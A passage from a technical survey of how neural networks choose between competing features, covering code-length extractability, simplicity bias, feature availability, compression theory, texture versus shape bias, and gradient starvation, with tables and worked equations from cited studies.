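*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) used code length to investigate a puzzling error by BERT, a language model from 2018. After fine-tuning to classify whether one sentence implies another, BERT predicts that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words. Word overlap was an imperfect guide even in training, where 10% of the overlapping pairs had the opposite label. Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. A better feature was therefore available to BERT, and the training data favored it over word overlap.

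Lovering and colleagues proposed that two things determine whether a fine-tuned model uses the intended feature: how extractable that feature is compared with its competitor, and how many counterexamples the training data contains. They measure relative extractability as the competing feature's code length divided by the intended feature's. Counterexamples are inputs that have the competing feature without the intended one. The easier the intended feature is to extract, the fewer counterexamples the model should need.

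The first test used an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one item at a time, trained from scratch on lists of ten numbers. The intended feature varied, but the competing feature was always whether the list contained a 2.

| Intended feature | Code length (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|
| The list contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| The list begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| Some number appears twice in a row | 242 |
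| The first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

The competing feature's code length was about 400 bits. Half of the 200,000 training lists had both features and half had neither. The researchers then replaced 0% to 50% of these lists with counterexamples. When the intended feature was the presence of a 1, making 0.1% of the data counterexamples was enough to bring the error to zero. When the intended feature was having the same first and last number, the network kept making errors even when counterexamples were a large share of the data.

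The two longest codes exceed the 200,000 bits needed to encode the labels without a model. Lovering and colleagues explain that networks trained on the small early blocks overfitted and then made confident mistakes on the next block. A very long code shows that a feature is hard for the network, but its exact length depends partly on how badly the network does in these early stages.

The main experiment used English sentences generated from simple grammars. The models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and the intended feature was one of three rules.

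- The verb agrees with its subject.
- Words like "ever" appear only where something like a negation permits them.
- A verb lacks its object only where the grammar allows a gap, as in "I know what you recognized".

The researchers combined these rules with competing features, such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words, to make 20 fine-tuning datasets. For example, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical and contains a negation word. The counterexample "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" also contains a negation word but is ungrammatical.

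Each dataset began with 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. The researchers set the share of counterexamples at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% and fine-tuned each model three times at each share. For every dataset, they recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score exceeded 0.99. An F-score combines false alarms and misses into one number, where 1 is perfect.

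They then compared these rates with the code lengths using Spearman correlations, which depend only on rank order. A correlation of −1 between relative extractability and the required rate would mean that datasets whose intended feature was relatively easier to extract always needed a lower rate of counterexamples.

| Model | Intended feature's code length | Competing feature's code length | Ratio of competing to intended |
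|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.44 | −0.71 | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | −0.73 | −0.74 |
| T5 | 0.48 | −0.27 | −0.67 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.36 | −0.49 | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.08 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

The ratio is the best predictor in every row, but for RoBERTa and GPT-2 it barely improves on the competing feature's code length alone. The difficulty of extracting the intended feature is a surprisingly weak predictor by itself. Whether the training data contain an easier alternative seems to matter more.

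When the intended feature was easier to extract than the other feature, the pretrained models tended to use it even in datasets with no counterexamples. The two features were perfectly confounded in those datasets, so this is close to a direct test of whether salience determines which feature a model uses when the labels fit both equally well.

### How far to trust the correlations

Twenty datasets are few, and they share grammars and vocabulary. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.50 from 20 independent points is compatible with a true value from about −0.8 to −0.1. The ranking of the models also depends on the outcome measure. On their project page, Lovering and colleagues correlate relative extractability with the average F-score over all counterexample rates. On this measure, RoBERTa has the strongest correlation (0.83), followed by BERT (0.79), GPT-2 (0.73) and T5 (0.57).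 The LSTM's correlation falls to 0.14. This is less surprising because the LSTM could learn the intended feature in only 11 of the 20 datasets even without a competing feature.

A more serious concern is that the predictor and the outcome are closely related. Voita and Titov trained a small probe on fixed activations, but Lovering and colleagues computed code length by fine-tuning the whole model, so they were predicting how a model behaves in one fine-tuning run from how quickly it learns in others. For the English sentences, they also estimated the intended feature's code length by training the model to separate counterexamples from sentences with both features, a distinction the model must also make to succeed in the main experiment.

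But this overlap can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the intended feature's code length would be the best predictor, because the overlap is greatest there, but it is the worst predictor for four of the five models. The competing feature's code length came from data in which the intended feature was always absent, so competition between the two features could not have affected it.

The outcome measure also has a gap, because the English test sentences had both features, neither, or only the competing one, but never only the intended one. A model that answers "grammatical" only when both features are present would get all of these right while still relying on the competing feature. The number lists did include cases with only the intended feature, and the networks with hard intended features learned to recognize that feature when a 2 was also present but not when the 2 was missing.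 Some of the language models counted as successes may have learned the same kind of rule.

Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown causation. To test for it, they suggest first training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on that feature more. They used template sentences and models from 2019 or earlier, so it is also unclear whether the relationship holds for natural data and current models, though the 2023 reinforcement learning study mentioned earlier extends the test to policies.

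Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, trained 25 versions of a search model, which turns documents and queries into vectors and matches them. A person's gender was easier to extract from the vectors than their occupation, and the models' search quality differed between queries about men and queries about women. To test whether easy extraction caused this difference, the researchers removed gender from the vectors. The difference remained, and they concluded that it came from the queries or the documents. This is a reason not to infer reliance from extractability, but it doesn't directly contradict Lovering and colleagues, because a gap in search quality is not the same as reliance on conflict cases.

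### Why a model can rely on a feature less and encode it more

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that training that reduces reliance on a feature usually makes the feature easier to extract. If extractability drives reliance, we might expect such training to make the feature harder to extract.

They studied methods that first train a deliberately weak model to pick up the competing feature, and then use it to adjust the training of the main model. One method multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

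$$(1 - p_b)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the right label and γ sets the strength of the correction. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, and one where it gives the right label only 30% has a weight of 0.49. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the competing feature can't explain.

Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT, with and without such corrections, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The conflict cases were pairs whose second sentence is a sequence of words from the first but doesn't follow from it. The researchers then fitted linear probes to the fixed activations to detect whether a pair had this word overlap.

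| Version of BERT | Accuracy on conflict cases | Compression of the overlap feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | | 1.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5% | 3.2 |
| Most effective correction | 57.6% | 4.7 |

Overlap caused far fewer errors in the corrected model, yet a probe could detect it more easily in the model's activations. Increasing γ made overlap even easier to extract. Improvement on conflict cases correlated positively with extractability in six of seven combinations of dataset and competing feature, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models. Individual exceptions included two methods that improved accuracy on conflict cases in another dataset but made overlap harder to extract.

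This is compatible with Lovering and colleagues' result because the two studies measured extractability at different times. Lovering and colleagues measured it in the pretrained model to predict what fine-tuning would pick up, while Mendelson and Belinkov measured it after fine-tuning. A model that has learned to treat overlapping pairs differently may need to detect the overlap to do so. The corrections also change what training rewards. They reduce the weight of examples that overlap explains, so they act somewhat like extra counterexamples, which Lovering and colleagues also found to reduce reliance.

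Mendelson and Belinkov also measured only the competing feature. Lovering and colleagues' predictor is a ratio comparing how easily the two features can be extracted, so it would still have moved in the expected direction if the corrections made the intended feature easier to extract by an even larger factor. Mendelson and Belinkov also probed for nine general linguistic properties, such as tense and sentence length, and found at most slight increases over ordinary fine-tuning. None of these was the intended feature, so we don't know whether the ratio moved as expected.

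The kind of correction matters as well. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) used code length to measure how strongly versions of BERT and RoBERTa encode the gender of the person in a biography. Retraining BERT-large on text with altered gendered words reduced the compression of gender in the final layer from 23.1 to 12.0. Applying the same technique to the finished model reduced it only to 20.3, and one other method applied afterwards to the smaller BERT-base slightly increased it. A model may drop a feature that training makes useless but keep track of one whose misuse is penalized. That would fit both sets of results, but nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same feature.

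### What more pretraining changes

A model can encode a feature well long before it relies on that feature over another. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained copies of RoBERTa on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They paired four linguistic features, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", with five surface features, such as whether the sentence contains "the". In each of the 20 resulting tasks, the two features always agreed in the training data and never in the test data.

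The researchers first checked whether each model could learn each feature on its own. Most scores were close to perfect, even for models with little pretraining. The main exceptions were two linguistic features, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. But when a linguistic feature competed with a surface feature, every model pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly followed the surface feature. Only the model pretrained on 30 billion words often followed the linguistic feature, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

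Replacing a small part of the training data with counterexamples revealed differences among the models that had all chosen the surface feature.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic feature begins to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already close to winning with none |

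These averages combine very different pairs of features. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length without any counterexamples, but strongly preferred capitalization to the linguistic feature. "Surface" features are therefore not equally salient, and a model's general preference for one type is a poor substitute for measuring its preference between two particular features.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models learn to represent linguistic features early in pretraining and learn which features matter much later. Lovering and colleagues' work suggests that the late change in preference may instead result from a gradual change in extractability. The early models' near-perfect scores are final accuracies, and linguistic features may have kept getting easier to extract long after accuracy stopped improving. Computing the code lengths of both features at each stage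 of pretraining would help decide between the two accounts. If the ratio of the code lengths stays flat while the preference changes, then models are learning something about which features to use that extractability does not capture.

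## Simplicity and availability: which feature is easiest to turn into a rule

Code length measures how much data a learner needs to pick up a feature, but it doesn't explain why some features need less data than others. A common explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions even when complex ones fit as well or better. On this view, a network should rely on the feature that gives the simplest rule, but researchers use "simple" in at least four senses.

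- A feature is *linear* if comparing a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold recovers it. Whether one bit is on is linear, but whether an odd number of four bits are on is not.
- A rule has *few pieces* if a few straight segments are enough to draw the boundary between its classes.
- A rule has a *short description* if it takes few bits to write down.
- A feature has a *large signal* if it changes the input a lot, for example by affecting many pixels.

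These senses can differ. For example, brightening a watermark gives it a larger signal but doesn't change the length of the rule for using it. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the field has no general, rigorous definition of a feature, which is why experiments on simplicity bias tend to use partly artificial datasets.

### Networks that ignore half of the image

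In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by counting the linear pieces in the rule needed to predict the label from it. Each input had 50 numbers, any one of which predicted the label perfectly. The simplest number was negative in one class and positive in the other. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands along the number line, so a rule had to switch its answer four times.

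To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled the values of some features between examples, which broke their connection with the label. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect on the network's answers, while shuffling the simple one reduced its accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were learnable.

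When the simplest number had five bands and the rest had seven, the networks relied only on the one with five, so the feature they relied on did not have to be linear.

Shah and colleagues then placed a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small photograph from CIFAR-10 to form a single image. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit, and shuffling the photographs did not change their output. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

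Predictivity could explain a little of this, since the digits allow perfect accuracy and the photographs apparently don't quite. It can't explain another experiment, in which the simple feature was right only 95% of the time and every complex feature was always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored 94–95% on new data, although the same networks reached 100% without that feature. With it, their accuracy on the training data was over 98%, so they had apparently memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a better rule. The researchers searched over learning rate, batch size and two other training settings but found no combination that helped.

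Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, where a linear feature competes with a three-band one. Training gives the linear feature far more weight because it has fewer pieces, even if its two classes are much closer together than those of the three-band feature.

Combining several networks, or training them to resist small input changes designed to fool them, did not make them use the complex features. Longer training doesn't seem to help either, since *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that the bias persisted late in training on similar joined images.

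In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found a way to make a network use the photograph. A weight matrix has *singular directions*, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along them. Yunis trained a small network on the joined images, recorded the top three input directions of each weight matrix, and then trained a new network that could not use those directions. Each later round blocked three more per matrix. In the first round, the top two directions in the first layer were digit detectors.

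Yunis tested each network by replacing cars with trucks and trucks with cars while leaving the digits unchanged. The swap had no effect in early rounds but caused errors on over 70% of the images in later rounds, so the later networks mostly relied on the photograph. They were also less accurate on ordinary test images because they were using a harder feature.

The network started using the photograph only after the method had blocked most of the usable information in the digit. The method therefore seems to remove the simplest feature and expose the next one, without changing the network's preference for simple features. It also depends on treating the weights as matrices, since a version that treated them as one long list of numbers failed. Muon, an optimizer that gives weaker directions relatively more influence, also failed.

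The method did not scale well. Yunis trained groups of larger networks on photographs and tested their activations with linear probes on a new classification task. Groups trained with the method scored 30.4%, against 29.8% for groups that differed only in their random starting weights. Penalizing similarity between the activations of different networks raised the score to 35.7%, but at language modelling, neither that penalty nor any of several alternatives did better than varying the starting weights alone.

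### Ranking colour, scale, shape and orientation

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compared four features at once (colour, scale, shape and orientation), using images of simple objects on a black background. Each feature had three possible values. In the training data the features always varied together, so that all the red objects might also be small, square and upright, and each feature predicted the label perfectly.

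The researchers then tested the networks on every combination. A network that follows only colour matches the label predicted by colour 100% of the time and the label predicted by each other feature 33% of the time, by coincidence. The match with colour was close to 100% in all three types of network: a fully connected network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. The ResNet also picked up some of the other features, in the order scale, shape, orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks followed scale instead.

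To measure complexity separately, Scimeca and colleagues trained ResNets of different sizes on one feature at a time. They recorded how many parameters a network needed to get its training error below 1%.

| Feature | Parameters needed | Place in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 | 4 |

The two rankings agree exactly, which would happen by chance one time in 24. A different measure did slightly worse. The researchers took a network that relied on one feature, disturbed its weights by increasing amounts, retrained it, and recorded how large a disturbance was needed to make it switch to another feature. This gave the order colour, shape, scale, orientation.

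Their explanation is that simple rules take up more of the space of possible weights. If we choose a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a function *f* is at most roughly

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* > 0 and *b* are constants. Every additional bit of description lowers this limit by the same factor. The explanation works only as far as training resembles a random choice among the weights that fit the data, and gradient descent is not literally that.

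On photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. But none of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, which suggests that they also used a feature that nobody had labelled. Even a correct ranking is of limited use if it leaves out the feature the networks rely on most.

Colour also shows why we can't use such contests to learn which kind of simplicity matters. The rule for using colour is short, but colour also has a large signal because every pixel of the object shows it.

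### Changing availability while the information stays the same

Hermann and colleagues separated these properties by generating data in which they could change a feature's availability without changing how well it predicts the label. Because they set the availability themselves, the change in availability causes any change in reliance that follows.

Each example has a label *y*, which is −1 or +1, and two hidden features, a shortcut $z_s$ and a core feature $z_c$. These are the competing and intended features. Each follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on $y\mu_s$ or $y\mu_c$, and within each class the two have a correlation of 0.6 in most experiments. The sign of a feature gives the right label with probability $\rho$, its predictivity, when

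$$\mu = \sqrt{2}\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(2\rho - 1)$$

where erf is the error function used to calculate areas under a bell curve. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of 1.28, and 0.85 needs 1.04. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9.

The network sees only a list of 100 numbers:

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c$$

Here $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random vectors of length 1, and the *amplifications* $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set the size of each signal. The formula adds no other noise, so multiplying a feature by 64 doesn't change the information available, and the best possible classifier makes the same decisions as before.

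The other way to change availability is *nesting*, which passes a feature's contribution through one or more random nonlinear layers before adding it to the input. A network can still recover the feature by undoing the layers, but more layers make this harder.

To measure reliance, the researchers tested each trained network on a 30 × 30 grid of values of the two features and calculated

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\operatorname{sign}(z_{s,i})\right| - \left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\operatorname{sign}(z_{c,i})\right|\right)$$

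where $n$ is 900 and $\hat y_i$ is the network's answer, coded as 0 or 1. A network that follows only the shortcut scores +1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses them equally scores 0. The bias is this score minus that of the best possible classifier. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, that classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight, so even a network that uses both equally has a positive bias.

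When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was amplified 64-fold relative to the core feature, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut. Nesting the core feature under more layers also increased this bias when the two signals were equally large.

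Linear networks had almost no bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced one. This fits the earlier comparison of probes. The linear networks were trained to minimize squared error, and a linear classifier trained this way approaches the noise-corrected direction. Amplifying a feature scales its signal and noise by the same factor, so it doesn't affect that direction.

The researchers also derived the bias mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, whose training behaves roughly like a *kernel* method, which makes predictions using a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. If the hidden units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. When two features are equally predictive, this is the more amplified one. A shortcut with a predictivity of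 0.85 overtakes a core feature with 0.9 once its amplification is 1.24 times the core feature's. The derivation uses an approximate kernel and assumes that the examples in each class are close together.

A companion theorem finds no bias in linear networks, but its test of sensitivity cannot detect any in this setting. The test changes the amplifications and checks whether the pattern of predictions changes. A linear network here can learn only one pattern, so the result is always zero. That pattern is the line joining the two class averages, which favours the larger feature, as the nearest-centroid calculation showed. The experiments are better evidence that trained linear networks have little bias.

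Image networks respond to size as well. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image and used their colours to represent the shortcut and the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as its area grew to five times that of the square. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even when the circle was less predictive.

In photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey all made the network rely more on the bird. The researchers repeated these tests with a linear probe on the activations of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs. The background's availability affected the probe too, though pretraining reduced reliance on the background overall. A linear probe can therefore rely on one feature over another because of the network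 that supplies its activations.

### When more data changes the choice

Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 training examples throughout their main experiments. In the theory of *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the choice of feature depends on the number of examples. The theory treats a learner as choosing the rule *p* that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot \text{KL}(p)$$

where *L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training examples, and KL(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode a label because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. The learner pays for the rule once but pays for its errors on every example.

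Suppose that a robust rule is longer than a spurious one but makes better predictions. The learner should switch at the number of examples *N*\* for which the two total costs are equal:

$$L_{\text{robust}} + N^* \,\text{KL}_{\text{robust}} = L_{\text{spurious}} + N^* \,\text{KL}_{\text{spurious}}$$

$$N^* = \frac{L_{\text{robust}} - L_{\text{spurious}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{spurious}} - \text{KL}_{\text{robust}}}$$

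If the robust rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per example, then *N*\* is 2,000/0.2 = 10,000. With 5,000 examples, the rule saves only 1,000 bits, which is less than the 2,000 extra bits needed to describe it. With 20,000 examples, it saves 4,000 bits.

In the earlier dataset of 1,000 passages, 50 of the 500 code passages are in English. Encoding the labels takes about 0.24 bits per passage with the best predictions based on language, and none with the code rule. If the code rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe, the learner switches to it after about 8,300 passages. With only 5 English code passages per 1,000, the difference falls to 0.04 bits per passage and the learner switches after about 49,000. With none, the difference is zero, so the learner never switches, however much data it gets. In this theory, a few counterexamples can therefore matter more than a lot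 of extra confounded data.

The researchers tested the theory on Colored MNIST, a task in which a network judges whether a coloured digit is at least 5. They estimated the description length of each rule by training separate networks on data where only one feature was informative and adding up the excess loss in the online code. Their predictions of which feature a network would rely on therefore did not depend on results from training runs where the features competed.

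In one scenario, the digit always gave the right label and the colour did so 75% of the time. Relying on colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label per example, but colour is easier to learn. As the theory predicted, networks relied on colour when they had little data and on the digit when they had more.

In the other scenario, more data made networks less robust. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, so a network that used only the digit could be right at most 85% of the time. A small watermark at the edge of each image showed whether red meant "at least 5" or the opposite. A network that used both colour and watermark could be right every time, but it had to memorize 100 watermark patterns. Networks relied on the digit at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark when they had more. A rule based on the watermark fails when the watermark is unfamiliar, so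 limiting the data here kept networks relying on the digit, the more robust feature.

The researchers then varied the noise and the number of watermarks, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switching points. The actual switches were more gradual than predicted, probably because a network can mix two features, whereas the theory covers only rules based on one feature type at a time. All of the networks were small, with two hidden layers, because estimating the costs requires training many networks from scratch.

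### Simple for which learner?

An old objection to measuring simplicity by description length is that the length depends on the language used. In a programming language with a built-in command for recognizing computer code, the rule "answer 1 if the passage is code" is one line long. In another language it might take thousands of lines. The standard reply is that switching languages changes every description length by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can easily exceed the difference between two features' description lengths, and then the choice of language can determine which feature ranks as simpler.

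The shortest possible description is also uncomputable, meaning no program can find it in every case. Scimeca and colleagues therefore searched only within one family of ResNets and counted parameters. Shah and colleagues' count of pieces has a similar limitation, because a nonlinear layer can rearrange five alternating bands into two groups that a single cut can separate.

The compression theory addresses the objection by measuring a rule's description length relative to a particular learner, including its architecture, training procedure and prior knowledge. Pretraining can shorten this description, much as adding a command to a language shortens some programs. If it shortens the robust rule's description by more than the spurious rule's, the learner switches to the robust rule with less data. This could explain why Warstadt and colleagues' models needed fewer counterexamples after more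 pretraining.

The ranking of features may vary only modestly among similar learners. The three architectures that Scimeca and colleagues tested all preferred colour, although they process images quite differently. But all three learned from scratch on the same pixels, so we can't tell from their agreement whether the ranking would hold for a pretrained model.

### Does texture really beat shape?

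The best-known ranking of this kind concerns networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on it classify objects by texture, while people classify them by shape. They used images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Their test set contained 1,280 such images, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the score as

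$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

where $n_s$ and $n_t$ are the numbers of images on which the network names the shape's class and the texture's class. Images on which it names neither drop out. A network that chose the shape 100 times, the texture 400 times and something else 780 times would have a shape bias of 0.2, based on fewer than half of the images.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the finding. They point out that the textures in these images also carry colour and fragments of outline, and fill the background as well as the object. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

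Hermann and colleagues' results suggest that filling the background with texture should make texture more available, because it then covers more pixels. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports this with the finding that removing the background texture raised networks' shape bias, even though the shapes had not changed.

Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter and disrupted shape by cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares. A coarse grid mainly affects the overall outline, while a finer one also breaks up local shapes.

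| | Texture smoothed | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| Humans | 98% | 97% | 76% |

*Share of original accuracy that remained.*

They conclude that the networks rely mainly on local shape. But on the researchers' own measures, the fine shuffle reduced shape information to 18% of its original level, while a nearly identical smoothing filter reduced texture only to 52%. This difference in suppression may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which could themselves confuse a network.

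The two tests also measure different things. Suppression measures how much a network needs a feature when the others are still available. A network could perform well without texture and still follow it when it conflicts with shape. Burgert and colleagues therefore give good reasons to doubt that the original conflict test was fair, but they do not show that networks would favor shape in a fair one.

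The ranking also varies with the training data. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images. Those trained on satellite images relied more on texture than the others, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

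## Order of learning: whether the feature learned first keeps control

Another way to rank two features is to see which one a network learns first during training. Learning a feature first may only reflect whatever makes it salient, or it may also help determine which feature the network ends up relying on, because once one feature explains the labels, the network has little error left from which to learn the other.

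### How researchers measure order

One method is to save copies of the network, called *checkpoints*, during training and test what each one relies on. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Every few passes through the data, they recorded the network's output for whole photographs of landbirds on land, for the birds alone, and for the backgrounds alone. The output for the backgrounds levelled off much sooner than the output for the birds.

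A second method is to fit a probe to each checkpoint, which shows when a feature becomes decodable but not when the network starts to use it.

The third method fits a probe before training, when the weights are still random. Random weights preserve a lot of information about the input, and some features better than others. This measurement avoids circularity because competition between the features cannot have influenced it.

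### How two features divide the credit

Suppose the input is just two numbers, one for language and one for code. The first is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, and in training both always have the same sign as the label *y*, which is 1 or −1. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get its output *f*. Gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

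$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y - f)\,x_i$$

where η is the learning rate. Both weights start at zero and respond to the same error, so the weight for language is always three times as large as the weight for code. A feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its input, which makes language's contribution nine times as large. When the error reaches zero, language supplies 0.9 of the output and code supplies 0.1. On a passage of Spanish prose, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the model calls it code.

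Credit therefore divides in proportion to squared size, as in the nearest-centroid calculation. Both contributions reach half of their final values at the same moment, so neither feature is learned first in this model. The speeds differ only if we train on one feature at a time. The error then shrinks nine times as fast with language as with code, which is also the ratio in which the two features divide credit when we train on both.

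Psychologists use the same rule to describe animal learning. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, each cue *i* has an associative strength $V_i$, which changes after every trial by

$$\Delta V_i = k\,S_i\,\bigl(V_{\max} - \textstyle\sum_j V_j\bigr)$$

where $S_i$ is the salience of the cue, $V_{\max}$ is the most strength that the outcome can support, and *k* is a learning rate. If we read $V_i$ as a feature's contribution and $S_i$ as its squared size, this is the linear model again.

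The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts *overshadowing*, in which an animal learns less about a faint cue when a strong one accompanies it. If a loud tone has a salience of 9 and a dim light has a salience of 1, the light ends up with a tenth of the strength it would have reached alone. The rule also predicts *blocking*, in which an animal that has already learned that the tone predicts food learns nothing about a light added later, because no prediction error remains. The first cue keeps control because the animal learned it first, even if the second is more salient.

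### Why depth makes the split more extreme

Adding layers makes learning more sequential. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning in Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied linear networks with several layers, which split their task into independent parts called *modes*. Each mode has a strength *s* that depends on how strongly the inputs and outputs vary together along it. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) restates the main result: a network that starts from small weights learns the modes one at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time roughly proportional to 1/*s*.

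In a two-layer network, the amount *a* of a mode that the network has learned grows as

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

Growth is slow while *a* is small, then speeds up, then levels off at *s*. If two modes have strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one is only 1.4% complete when the stronger one is half complete.

These modes are separate parts of the task, so the network eventually learns them all. The head start matters more when the two features are alternative ways to predict one label. Suppose language and code each pass through their own chain of two weights, and the product of the weights in each chain starts at 0.001. With inputs of size 3 and 1 as before, the credit is then split about 140 to 1. If the first layer mixes the two inputs, the split stays close to 9 to 1.

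Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) called the general effect *gradient starvation*, in their paper of the same name. The first feature to reduce the loss also removes the gradient that the network needs to learn the others. With the logistic loss, which is common for classifiers, each example affects the weights in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma}}$$

where γ is the *margin*, the size of the output in the direction of the right answer. This factor is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A feature that produces a margin of 4 across the training set therefore reduces the pressure to learn anything else to less than a twentieth.

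One remedy is to penalize large outputs, which keeps margins small. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) proves that as this penalty grows, a linear network's decision boundary approaches the one squared error would give. That boundary can still favour the shortcut, so large margins are not the only cause of the problem.

### Colour before shape, and shape before texture

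*What shapes feature representations?* found that networks usually come to represent whichever feature was easier to decode before training. Hermann and Lampinen generated images of objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 networks, probes decoded colour perfectly, shape less well and texture least well.

They then trained networks on data in which two of these features were perfectly correlated. After training on colour and shape, probes decoded colour much better than shape, and after training on shape and texture, they decoded shape better than texture. Both results match the order in the untrained networks. In some AlexNet layers, the less decodable feature was harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. But the researchers tested only two pairs of features, and the results show only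 what the networks represented.

A second experiment did measure reliance, using inputs of 32 bits. A linear rule could extract the easy feature from the first half, while the hard feature was a parity of bits in the second half, which requires a nonlinear calculation. The researchers kept the hard feature's accuracy at 90% and varied the easy feature's from 50% to 100%. They tested reliance on each feature by making the other uninformative. The network relied more on the easy feature than the hard one even when the easy one was only 80% accurate.

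The hard feature was reliably decodable only when the network was using it, and more powerful nonlinear probes did little better. The easy feature was fairly decodable even when it did not predict the label. A later classifier could therefore recover little of the hard feature from a network that had ignored it. The networks were small and trained on only 256 examples, so more data might have changed the result.

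### A measure based on the training kernel

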